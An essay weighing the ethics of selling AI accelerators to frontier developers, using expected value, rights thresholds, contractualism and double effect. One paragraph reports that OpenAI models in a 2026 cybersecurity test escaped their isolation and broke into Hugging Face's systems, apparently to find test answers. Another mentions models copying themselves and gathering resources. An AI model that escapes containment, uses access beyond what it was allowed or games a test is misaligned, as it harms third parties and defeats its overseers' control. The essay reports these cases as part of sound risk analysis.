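Douglas lists six objections to his procedure, though he doesn't say whether they succeed. Two of them are that we have no good common scale for an evening of gaming, an early diagnosis and a collapsed society, and that our estimates of values and probabilities will often be badly wrong. He thinks a rough sum is still useful despite these problems. The flu scientist could count years of healthy life, think separately about anything this leaves out, and treat the total as an imperfect guide.

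People who calculate expected value are often biased. They tend to exaggerate outcomes that affect themselves, and they respond too weakly to the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, so a chip company may misjudge how dangerous its best customers are. Careful calculation also takes a lot of work. Douglas replies that the right choice could be the one with the highest expected value even if calculating isn't the best way to find it. People might do better with simple rules, or with a committee of experts for hard cases. If they know they usually underestimate the worst outcomes, they can give those outcomes extra weight.

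The remaining objections are to expected value itself. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and, separately, a 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is zero, the same as doing nothing, but a cautious person would do nothing. Many philosophers also think a harm counts for less against someone who foresees it without intending it, or who only makes it possible for another person to do wrong. Douglas suggests including such views in the calculation as weights. If the chip company multiplies the harm of the catastrophe by ten out of caution, its break-even probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, because the buyer would cause it, the probability rises to 1%. Either change moves the break-even probability more than halving the benign share would.

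In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the psychologist Michael Smithson describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various reasons why a car might not start. They gave a cause a higher probability when the list named it than when it was included in a catch-all category of other causes. So experts asked for the chance of "a catastrophe" will probably give a lower figure than experts asked separately about engineered viruses, loss of control and misuse by governments. Smithson suggests asking some experts the first way and others the second, and treating the answers as lower and upper estimates.

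Experts are also too confident. When researchers ask people for ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the ranges typically contain it less than half the time.

Suppose experts put the probability of catastrophe between 0.001% and 1%, a range that includes the break-even figure of 0.1%. According to the standard theories of imprecise probability, these probabilities alone give the company no reason to prefer either selling or not selling. The company could wait for better evidence or look for a policy that depends less on the unknown probability.

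### Refusing only the risky buyer

So far the company has had to choose between selling a million chips and selling none. That choice makes the benign-use defence sound strong, but few companies face it. If the company can tell which 10,000 chips are going to the risky use, it can refuse to sell those and sell the rest. It should then compare these totals:

- sell to everyone: 9.9 million − *p* × 10 billion
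- refuse only the risky buyer: 9.9 million

The gamers and radiologists get their chips whether or not the company supplies the risky buyer, so the 9.9 million appears on both lines and cancels. The company can justify that sale only by its own profit from it and whatever good the buyer does.

Suppose, generously, that the risky chips are also worth 10 units each, or 100,000 units altogether. The risky sale then breaks even at a 0.001% probability of catastrophe. When all the sales were judged together, the break-even probability was about a hundred times as high, because that calculation included benefits that people would have enjoyed without the risky sale. This mistake grows as the company sells more gaming cards. If it sells another nine million, the break-even probability for all its sales together rises to 1%, even though the 10,000 risky chips are the same as before.

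Real screening makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly turns away 2% of the benign customers and removes only 80% of the risk, and that the risky chips again count as worth nothing. The company then has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Benefit (units) | Expected harm (units) | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 9.9 million | *p* × 10 billion | below 0.0025% |
| Screen buyers | 9.7 million | *p* × 2 billion | between 0.0025% and 0.49% |
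| Sell to nobody | 0 | 0 | above 0.49% |

At a probability of 0.05%, for instance, the benefits of selling to everyone outweigh the risk, but the company should still screen its buyers, because screening keeps 98% of the benefits and removes most of the danger. Screening also helps the benign customers as a group, because they can keep buying until the probability reaches nearly 0.5%, whereas without screening the company should stop selling altogether once it passes 0.1%.

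Smithson shows more generally why a third option matters. If the best outcome is scored as 1 and the worst as 0, letting a project go ahead at odds of ten to one against misuse has an expected value of 10/11. Suppose someone wants a ban unless the odds are better than that. If a ban would remove all risk of misuse, she must think that a world with the ban is worth at least 10/11 too, so that the ban gives up very little of the possible value. She doesn't have to believe this if she can also choose regulation. In one of Smithson's examples, where a ban gives up almost a third of the possible value, she would regulate once the chance of misuse passed 1 in 11 and ban only once it passed 1 in 3.

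The benign uses matter again if the company can't separate them from the risky one. If screening turned away half the benign customers and removed only a tenth of the risk, it would never be the best policy. The company would again be choosing between selling to everyone and selling to nobody, with a break-even probability of 0.1%. A maker of gaming cards that sells through shops may be in that position, but a company that negotiates with a frontier developer over a hundred thousand accelerators isn't. Renting through cloud companies does make its buyers harder to tell apart. An honest benign-use defence therefore depends mainly on the claim that the seller can't separate the uses, and a seller who makes that claim should be able to say what screening it has tried.

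### "Someone else will sell it"

In Douglas's flu example, nobody else could make the discovery, which he admits is unrealistic. In practice, if a scientist abandons a project, another team may do the work, so either choice carries risk. A chip company can similarly argue that if it refuses a sale, a rival may make it.

Let *r* be the chance that a rival supplies the risky buyer anyway, and let *B* be the good that the buyer does with the chips. The difference that the company makes by selling is

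(1 − *r*) × (*B* − *p* × *C*)

where *C* is the cost of the catastrophe. If *p* is 0.1% and *C* is 10 billion, the expected harm is 10 million units. With a 90% chance that a rival steps in, refusing prevents only 1 million units of expected harm. The company is right that its refusal would achieve less than it seems to.

But *r* shrinks the benefits by the same proportion. If *B* is 100,000 units, the company can take credit for only 10,000 of them, because the buyer would probably have done the same good with a rival's chips. If the harm outweighed the benefit a hundred to one before, it still does. A rival's willingness to sell can therefore make a bad sale matter less, but can't make it good. The company's profit doesn't shrink this way, but a rival that made the sale instead would get the profit, so society as a whole gains nothing extra.

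The argument that a rival would make the sale anyway also applies to benign customers, since a rival willing to supply the frontier developer would probably supply gamers and hospitals too. A company that counts only a tenth of the catastrophe for this reason can't take full credit for the hospitals' scans.

The chance that a rival would supply the buyer instead is rarely close to 100% for goods as scarce as accelerators. Even if a rival eventually did, the delay would have some value if it gave other people time to make the training safer.

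Rival suppliers can also face what Smithson calls a social dilemma, in which several people each do what suits them and all end up worse off. He distinguishes this from a trade-off, in which one person weighs good against bad. He considers two countries deciding whether to destroy their smallpox stocks. Both might be safer if neither kept any, but each may be afraid of being the only one without. Two chip companies could be in a similar position. Each says truthfully that the other will supply the buyer, so both keep selling, though they would both prefer that neither did. In that case the excuse is true only because both companies use it. Smithson notes that people find such dilemmas easier to solve when they face them repeatedly, since they can learn to trust each other and check that promises are kept. Chip companies face this one with every large order, although competition law may limit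 what they can agree.

Someone who thinks it matters who does the harm will be even less persuaded by the argument that the buyer could go elsewhere. A pharmacist who sells arsenic to a man he knows is planning a murder can't defend himself by saying the man could have bought it across the road. In the same collection, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argues that the duty not to do harm includes a strong, though not absolute, duty not to give other people the means to do it.

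### Risks that don't average out

The usual reason for maximising expected value is that it works best in the long run. Hansson (2004) illustrates this with seat belts in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If experts expect 300 road deaths a year when belts are compulsory and 400 when they are optional, a seat-belt law will save about 100 lives a year, because luck evens out over so many accidents. Hansson points out that luck doesn't even out for something like a nuclear war, since there are no other civilisations whose survival could make up for the loss of ours. Expected value may still be a sensible guide to such risks, but it needs some other justification.

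Hansson also objects that these sums leave out who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying. Or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends him in and 10 if she releases the gas. Hansson says a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and violate his rights.

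The sum for the million chips also treats separate people as though they were one person, because it subtracts the expected harm to everybody from the total benefit to customers.

### Rights and thresholds

If my right not to be killed included an absolute right not to be exposed to even a small chance of death, it would be wrong for you to drive through any town where I live. *Threshold deontology* is a natural compromise on which we may not violate people's rights for a somewhat better result, but may do so once enough is at stake. Its proponents can add a threshold for probability, below which a risk doesn't violate anyone's rights.

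Hansson reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that it's hard to see how traditional theories of rights could justify a minimum probability of harm when they have no minimum amount of harm. Even stealing a pin violates its owner's rights. A probability threshold would therefore have to come from outside the theory. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights haven't got beyond philosophical sketches.

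According to Hansson, people who propose limits most often treat a risk of death as negligible below one in 100,000 or one in a million, and it is hard to find anyone who sets the limit above one in 10,000. If the catastrophe in the chip example would kill everybody, a 0.1% chance of it gives each person a one in 1,000 chance of dying, which is ten times the highest of these limits. A risk can therefore pass the expected-value test and still be far too high for anyone who accepts such limits.

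The other threshold, for how much has to be at stake, doesn't help the seller much either. A threshold deontologist who might let a government endanger a few people to save thousands would be much less willing to let a company endanger people so that millions could play video games with better graphics. And when the company can refuse only the risky buyer, the benign uses aren't at stake, however valuable they are.

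### Whether the people at risk share the benefits

Hansson prefers to start with a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and then ask what can override it. It isn't enough for the benefits to somebody to exceed the risk, because that would let us endanger one person for another's profit. But if the person at risk had to benefit from each risky action herself, strangers couldn't drive past her house. He therefore looks at whole systems of risk-taking. Drivers accept the danger from each other's cars, and two people may each live near a factory whose products the other uses. Hansson concludes that other people may expose someone to a risk only within a wider system of shared risks that leaves her better off and is also "equitable". He adds the second condition because a system could leave the people who do dangerous work only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

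If frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, nearly everyone bears it, while the benefits of the chips are spread much less evenly. An Nvidia shareholder gets a great deal and a gamer gets a fair amount. A farmer who has never used a computer may get a better weather forecast and perhaps, one day, a better medicine. The seller could argue that these benefits are enough to make the system work to the farmer's advantage, but it would be hard to call his share fair.

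The argument also depends on what counts as the system. If it includes every use of every chip, the farmer may come out ahead. But he would do even better under a system that kept the forecasts and left out the risky training, so the forecasts are a poor reason to expose him to that training. Hansson warns, when discussing expected value, that how people group decisions can strongly influence the result. The fairest way to apply his rule is to take the smallest part of the system that people could refuse on its own and ask whether that part works to the farmer's advantage.

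Compensation often helps to justify everyday risks, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes. A careless driver's insurer can pay the person he injures, but no chip company could pay for a global catastrophe, which might leave no survivors to compensate.

### Frick and the strongest complaint

Contractualism is another theory in which benefits to different people don't add up. In T. M. Scanlon's version, as summarized in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of strangers a mild headache, we should save Ann, because no single stranger has a complaint as strong as hers.

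Risk complicates this, because we don't know in advance who will have the complaint. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that we should judge an action by the prospects it gives each person when we act. Rüger (2018) explains the view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die if we choose it. But if full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child can expect 9.99 from the riskier vaccine and 8 from the safer one. We could therefore tell every parent that we had chosen the better gamble for their child.

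A 0.1% chance that everyone dies gives each of us the same odds as those children. For someone with forty years left to live, it shortens expected life by about fifteen days. Plenty of people would probably give up fifteen days for what GPUs do for them, but someone who gets nothing from the chips would not, so the seller can't tell everybody that the sale was in their interest. On Frick's view, we then compare the strongest complaints on each side. A patient who will die without a scan has a much stronger complaint than somebody who loses fifteen days. If refusing the risky buyer would deny the patient her scan, Frick would have to allow the sale. If she can have the scan anyway, she has no complaint, and we compare the complaints of the people at risk with the buyer's.

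Rüger thinks Frick's view goes wrong when we don't know who the victim will be. In Rüger's example, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent scars that lower their well-being to 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if one unknown person dies and 9.52 if 25 are scarred, so on Frick's view you should let the villain kill the one. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you should do.

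One version of contractualism judges an act by the complaints people will have once the results are in. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, explains that on this view we can't discount a death because it was unlikely. Zameska gives an example in which you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at somebody, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska thinks a contractualist should destroy the box, because there is certainly someone in front of the gun to whom you owe a justification, and there may be nobody in the box. Anyone alive today who would suffer in an AI catastrophe is like the person in front of the gun. We don't know whether the harm will happen, but we know they exist, so a seller can't dismiss them as merely statistical.

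### Steel and electricity

If we can't discount unlikely deaths, though, we may not be able to do anything. Steel and electricity go into every data centre, and some steel will probably end up in a laboratory where somebody tries to make a plague. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many principles meant to replace adding up harms and benefits still add them up. The rest, she says, "would rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary activities that carry some risk of harming others. Expected-value reasoning has a similar weakness, since somebody can always imagine a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

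Waisman observes in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* that negligence law accepts some risk to others as an unavoidable part of social life, including the risks from skyscrapers, prescription drugs and power plants.

There are good reasons to treat most steel in the same way. A merchant who stopped selling it altogether would take away something that almost everyone needs, including the people at risk. If he refused only the builder of a frontier data centre, the builder would almost certainly buy from another merchant. If the chance of that is 99.99%, refusing prevents 1,000 of the 10 million units of expected harm in the chip example, and the burden of investigating the customer might outweigh that. A chip company with a 90% chance of being replaced would prevent 1 million units by refusing, which would justify a lot of investigation.

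Very speculative harms are matched by equally speculative benefits. A girder could end up in a terrorist's laboratory or in one that finds a cure for a disease, and unless we have evidence that one is more likely than the other, the two possibilities roughly cancel. The danger from training frontier AI models is disputed, but it isn't speculative in this sense, because people, including some who run the companies that buy the chips, can describe how the harm might happen.

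The argument does apply to some sales of electricity. A power company that serves a whole city can't tell which kilowatt-hours will help someone do harm, and cutting off the city would be terribly wrong. But when it signs a contract to deliver a gigawatt to a single frontier data centre, it knows the customer, it could refuse without cutting off anyone else, and the customer may wait years for another supplier. If the training done there carries a catastrophic risk, the power company is in much the same position as the chip company, and also supplying hospitals doesn't justify the contract.

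## When the risky use is itself mostly beneficial

The million-chip example counted the good a risky buyer might do as zero, which is too low for frontier training. Frontier models help people with medicine, mathematics and software, and Nvidia's own engineers use them as coding agents. If training these models carries a catastrophic risk, then the dangerous use of the chips itself has mostly beneficial results. This is *nested dual use*, and it gives the seller a better argument than the benefits to gamers do.

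### A dilemma without a malicious user

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes Miller and Selgelid, whose well-meaning researcher faces a dilemma "because of the potential actions of others". Frontier training is different. The buyer is usually a lawful company that uses accelerators for exactly what their makers advertise, so a seller who watches for diversion will usually find none. The training is also hard to separate into good and bad parts. When a model gets better at chemistry, the same changes to its weights may make it better at designing both medicines and poisons.

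The nearest precedent is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to stop them. After the bird flu experiments on ferrets, people first worried that someone might release such a virus on purpose. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) describes how the worry spread to laboratory accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 until December 2017. A company that sold equipment to one of those laboratories would have been in a position a little like a chip company's, though few pieces of laboratory equipment matter as much to an experiment as accelerators do to a training run.

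Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest calling a technology dual-use if people could do large-scale harm with it through "malevolent or negligent use". That covers a careless developer who means well. They would put research on large language models in this category without banning it, and they recommend separate tests for deliberate abuse and for unintentional harm. But even a careful developer could cause harm through bad luck, so a chip company needs to consider more than whether its customers are malicious or careless.

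### Misuse, accidents and the race

Frontier training could lead to a catastrophe in at least three ways, and the chip company stands in a different relation to each.

**Misuse.** Someone might use a finished model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. This is close to the standard dilemma, except that the developer stands between the chip company and the wrongdoer. The developer can refuse requests and close accounts, which the chip company can't do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes roughly this, by distinguishing harmful uses of a capability from beneficial ones and blocking only the harmful ones.

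It seems reasonable for a chip company to leave most of this work to the developer. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) considers a similar arrangement in which scientists pursue the truth and regulators worry about how people will use it. This can be efficient because it avoids duplicated work and gives each task to whoever does it best. But Douglas points out that it depends on everyone doing their part. If the regulators neglect theirs, the scientists can't carry on as though someone were checking. A chip company likewise can't rely on safeguards it has reason to think are missing. It has especially little to rely on when a developer posts its model's weights online.

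According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Fortune (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to find answers to the test. No malicious customer was involved, so refusing malicious customers would not have helped. If a worse accident of this kind happened, the chip company couldn't point to a wrongdoer whose free choice came between its sale and the harm.

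The supplier also could not easily plead ignorance, since some of its customers have published warnings. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström compares this with a Manhattan Project study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists thought this very unlikely but also wanted further work, and the test went ahead.

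Developers may train and release models sooner than they would like because their rivals are doing the same. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this pressure as a source of risk, and explains that large models cost so much that losing the competition can damage a company financially. The pressure can cause harm even if nobody misuses anything, because it leaves every developer less time to be careful.

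Screening customers one at a time does little about a race between AI developers. If Nvidia refuses one developer, it may only give the lead to another, perhaps a less careful one. But a dominant supplier can slow several developers at once by shipping fewer chips, which no developer can do alone. A company that sells to every competitor also encourages each of them to buy more.

Risks that look tolerable one model at a time can also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance that continued AI development wipes out humanity. He calls this figure his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

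0.98³⁵ = 0.49

so catastrophe would be slightly more likely than not. The risks may not be independent, since a model much like an earlier harmless one is probably harmless too. But each developer could honestly call its own 2% acceptable while a company that supplied them all was contributing to something much worse.

### How adding layers shrinks the harmful share

Suppose a company sells a million chips. Laboratories buy 30% of them, use half of those for training, and 1% of the results of that training are harmful. The company could then multiply

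0.30 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.0015

and announce that only 0.15% of its chips do any harm. To see what is wrong with this, suppose that the training produces 100 models of equal size and that one of them will do a billion units of harm.

| What the harmful model is compared with | Harmful share | Expected harm (units) |
|---|---|---|
| All the models the laboratories train | 1% | 1 billion |
| Everything the laboratories do with the chips | 0.5% | 1 billion |
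| Everything all the buyers do with the chips | 0.15% | 1 billion |
| The same, plus nine million gaming cards | 0.015% | 1 billion |

The share falls with each layer, but the harm stays the same because the extra uses in the lower rows don't prevent it.

Multiplying the factors is reasonable if the company knows nothing about a buyer. In that case, 0.15% is a fair estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen chip will contribute to the harmful model. But each factor averages over something the company might know. The estimate rises to 0.5% once the company learns that the buyer is a laboratory, and to 1% once it also learns that the chips are for training. A company that quotes 0.15% while negotiating with a frontier developer about a training cluster is ignoring what the customer has just told it.

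People can dilute responsibility in much the same way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers may take responsibility only for the components they control and overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. Some of the difficulty in assigning responsibility is real. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody in the chain understands the whole system, so it would be unfair to put the full burden on any one party.

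Still, several people can share responsibility without each of them having less of it. If a cook, a waiter and a manager all know that the oysters are bad and serve them anyway, we don't divide the blame by three. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want to spread responsibility along the chain, and they compare a researcher's responsibility for an AI system to a parent's for a child, which is real but limited. Their list runs from the programmers to the final user and doesn't mention chip makers, but a chip maker that knows what its customer is building could reasonably be added.

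### The opposite error

A critic can make the opposite mistake by counting all frontier training as harmful use. In the example, 150,000 chips go to training, so the critic would say that 15% of the company's chips do harm. That is a hundred times the company's figure, but the expected harm is still a billion units.

The critic's figure also leaves out any good the other 99 models do, and any good the harmful one does before it goes wrong. Under that figure, a doctor's use of a frontier model to check a diagnosis counts as part of the damage. Some of the training may even reduce the danger, if it produces models that help researchers test other models.

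A defender of frontier training might reply that even a 15% share would be fine if training does enough good. This is a better argument than the company's because it concerns the size of the benefits rather than the number of layers. It is disputed whether the *seller* may rely on it.

### The case for counting downstream benefits

In the million-chip example, each of the 10,000 risky chips did 10 units of good, and selling them broke even at a 0.001% probability of catastrophe. If frontier training is far more valuable than gaming, so that each of those chips does 10,000 units of good, the sale is worth 100 million units and breaks even at 1%. The case for the sale therefore depends heavily on whether these benefits count in the seller's favour.

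The simplest reason to count the benefits is fairness. Critics trace a catastrophe back from the model to the chips, so they should be willing to trace a cure back the same way. But a supplier that takes credit for its customers' discoveries can't then disclaim all responsibility for the harm those customers cause.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes an unusually bold case that the benefits could outweigh enormous risks. He thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose the average person now has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if everybody's risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance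 that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. It also depends on an enormous benefit, 1,400 extra years of life, which no one has yet gained from a chatbot.

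A surgical patient also decides for herself. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, which AI companies haven't done. Häggström admits that giving each person a veto would stop almost every large project, so he asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk. In a later reply to Bostrom, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A chip company is even further from having consent than a developer, since most people at risk don't know it is making a decision.

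Who gets the benefits also matters. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that those who build advanced technologies ought to use them to benefit humanity. A supplier that justifies a sale by its benefits to everyone should have some reason to think the customer will share those benefits.

### Benefits that people could get more safely

The opposing view is that a benefit helps justify a risk only if people couldn't get that benefit with less risk. Under US policy on dangerous virus research, for example, funders may pay for an experiment only if no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question more safely.

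Evans thinks the rule is far too easy to satisfy, because changing the method nearly always changes the question a little. He would ask whether a different experiment could serve the same ends, such as better vaccines. A review he cites found the risky methods uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research.

He gives an example in which a risky experiment has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion. A safer experiment has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million.

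| | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky experiment | 9,000,000 | 100,000 | 8,900,000 |
| Safer experiment | 8,910,000 | 1,000 | 8,909,000 |

The risky experiment does far more good than harm, and it is still the wrong choice, because the safer one saves 9,000 more lives.

Frontier developers could use the "same question" reply too. No narrow model does everything a general one does, so in that sense nothing can replace frontier training. Under Evans's test, we would consider each benefit separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that narrow systems for medicine or science might be safe to operate if their limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, although several narrow systems could still collude. Protein and weather models already work without frontier-scale training, but a general coding agent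 may be harder to replace.

It also matters which activity produced a benefit. In the dispute over virus research, *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* objects to defenders who cited a COVID-19 vaccine made with a virus that can't reproduce, because nobody had feared that vaccine would cause a pandemic. None of the experiments they listed that created or strengthened a potential pandemic virus had led to an approved product. A chip company makes the same mistake when it cites a protein model as a benefit of frontier training.

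Measuring the benefits is difficult. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that one established analysis lists 21 types of harm from language models, but that the benefits are hard to quantify, partly because nobody designed the models for a specific purpose. They also warn that people can manipulate comparisons of harms and benefits. The scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus added a statement about protecting public health only in a late revision of their paper, next to an admission of "historical curiosity".

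It is right to count only the benefits that would be unavailable without the sale, but this shouldn't reduce them to zero. Suppose narrower models could supply 90 million of the 100 million units of good in the chip example, at almost no risk. The frontier sale then adds 10 million units, and its break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is still a hundred times higher than the earlier 0.001%.

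Waiting can be a safer alternative as well, and here Bostrom's position is closer to his critics' than it first appears. He accepts that a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon. On his figures, about one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. If launching now carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below roughly 18%:

0.975 × 0.82 ≈ 0.80

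Waiting is often best in his fuller models too, mostly for less than ten years. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. So the disagreement is largely about how much safer a year of delay would make us, and how many people would die in the meantime of something AI could have cured.

But a developer can pause at the end only if it can tolerate its rivals catching up. A chip company that relies on Bostrom's argument should therefore care whether its customers would be able to pause. If it sells each of them as many chips as it can make, it may leave none of them willing to.

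## Double effect and the seller's intention

Presumably nobody at Nvidia wants an AI catastrophe, and under the benign-use defence, this counts in the company's favour. Many philosophers would agree that intention matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm that you merely foresee, even when causing it deliberately would be wrong. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a private person may never intend to kill but wanted to allow killing in self-defence. He argued that fending off an attacker can have two effects, saving your own life and ending the attacker's, and that you need to intend only the first.

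The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the modern version of the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Most people think only the second pilot could be acting permissibly, because only the first needs the civilians to die.

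### The four conditions

Suzanne Uniacke sets out the traditional conditions in her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. A person may cause a foreseen harm if

1. the act is good in itself, or at least neither good nor bad,
2. she doesn't intend the harm,
3. the good effect comes directly from the act and not by way of the harm, and
4. the good effect is important enough to make up for the harm.

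In Uniacke's example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. She swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing, although she can see that she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The doctrine permits this, but it wouldn't if she were only avoiding a dog or a fence.

Suppose a company sells fifty thousand accelerators to a frontier developer. The sale easily meets the first condition, because selling a processor is about as neutral as an act can be. A critic could redescribe the act as "equipping a dangerous training run", but the other conditions cover that danger anyway.

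Uniacke tests for the second condition by having the driver ask whether her plan would still succeed if, against expectation, she missed the pedestrian. It would, so she doesn't intend to hit him. The chip company also passes. If the developer trains its model and nothing terrible happens, the company has still been paid, and its customer will probably buy more. By contrast, a dealer who arms both sides of a civil war in the hope that a longer war will bring more orders fails the test, because his plan depends on the fighting continuing.

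The company also meets the third condition, because its revenue comes from the customer and not from a disaster. But the good effect must come from the act itself, so the company can't cite the benefits of its other sales.

In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the second condition, someone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. A company that can refuse one buyer and serve the rest can run a chip business without the risky sale. The company might reply that we should judge the act of running a chip business, which serves everybody. That is a fair description of its activity, but it doesn't justify a sale the business could do without.

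The remaining condition, the fourth, requires weighing the benefits against a small chance of disaster. The theologian Peter Cataldo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, lists five things to consider: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. A chip seller can say that the catastrophe is far from certain and that a rival might have supplied the chips, but it has little defence on the size of the harm.

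The second condition, that the agent not intend the harm, is only one of four, though people often treat it as the whole doctrine. A doctor who gives a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may intend only to stop the pain, but nobody thinks this makes the dose permissible. Likewise, a chip company that has shown it doesn't intend a catastrophe has met a condition that nearly every merchant meets, but it still has to meet the other three.

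### What the seller wants the buyer to do

A seller usually wants something from its customer besides the money. We can find out what by applying Uniacke's test to the training instead of the catastrophe. If the developer unexpectedly left its fifty thousand accelerators unused, a seller that wanted only a single payment would still have got what it wanted. But Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and is providing credit support for a data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI. A supplier in that position needs its customers' models to work and sell, so it intends the training as a means to its own returns.

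The chip company still doesn't intend the catastrophe, and it probably doesn't intend the risk either. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes intending a harm from intending a risk with the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The surgeon doesn't intend to kill him, but she does intend to expose him to the risk of the operation, because that is how she hopes to save him. The chip company doesn't plan to achieve anything by exposing people to risk. If somebody found a way to train the same model in perfect safety, the company would be just as happy and sell just as many chips.

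This could change if the supplier began to profit from a developer's carelessness. Suppose it urged a developer to skip two months of safety testing so that the developer would order its next cluster sooner. The supplier would then be using the developer's carelessness as a means to an earlier sale, and "we only wanted to sell chips" would no longer fully describe its plan.

### Uniacke and the bartender

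Uniacke doesn't think dual-use dilemmas are typical cases of double effect. The driver with no brakes is almost certain to hit the pedestrian, hits him directly, and can't save the children without hitting him. Someone facing a dual-use dilemma often can't tell how likely misuse is, and any misuse would happen indirectly, through another person's choice.

Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine can't cover harm done by someone else, although the discussion so far seems to favor the seller. She describes three cases to work out when a person is responsible for such harm.

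- The driver swerves, and will hit the pedestrian only because somebody jostles him into the path of the car.
- The Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding, and you refuse.
- You take a job as a bartender, knowing that sooner or later, however careful you are, you will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody.

In the second case, your refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to hurt the hostage. In the other two, your action helps another person do wrong. Uniacke thinks the bartender's case is the closest of the three to dual use, because the bartender performs a positive act and the harm comes later, through another person's choice.

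From this she concludes that you are responsible for what another person does if two conditions hold: when you act, you can reasonably foresee that he will do it, and your act gives him the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that you must take the harm into account when you decide what to do, that other people can call on you to explain yourself, and that you deserve some blame if you have no justification or excuse. She doesn't mean that you are guilty. Meeting both conditions is enough to make you responsible, but there may be other ways of becoming so.

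She says that people discussing dual use tend to focus on the first condition and ask how likely the misuse is. She wants them to notice the second, because someone who has supplied the means has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander has. For example, a person who poured a drunk man's drinks has more reason than a bystander to stop him from driving.

A bartender meets this duty by refusing to serve a man who is swaying and has his car keys on the bar, and perhaps by calling him a taxi. The fact that most of her customers walk home is a good reason to keep the bar open, but it doesn't give her a reason to serve him another drink.

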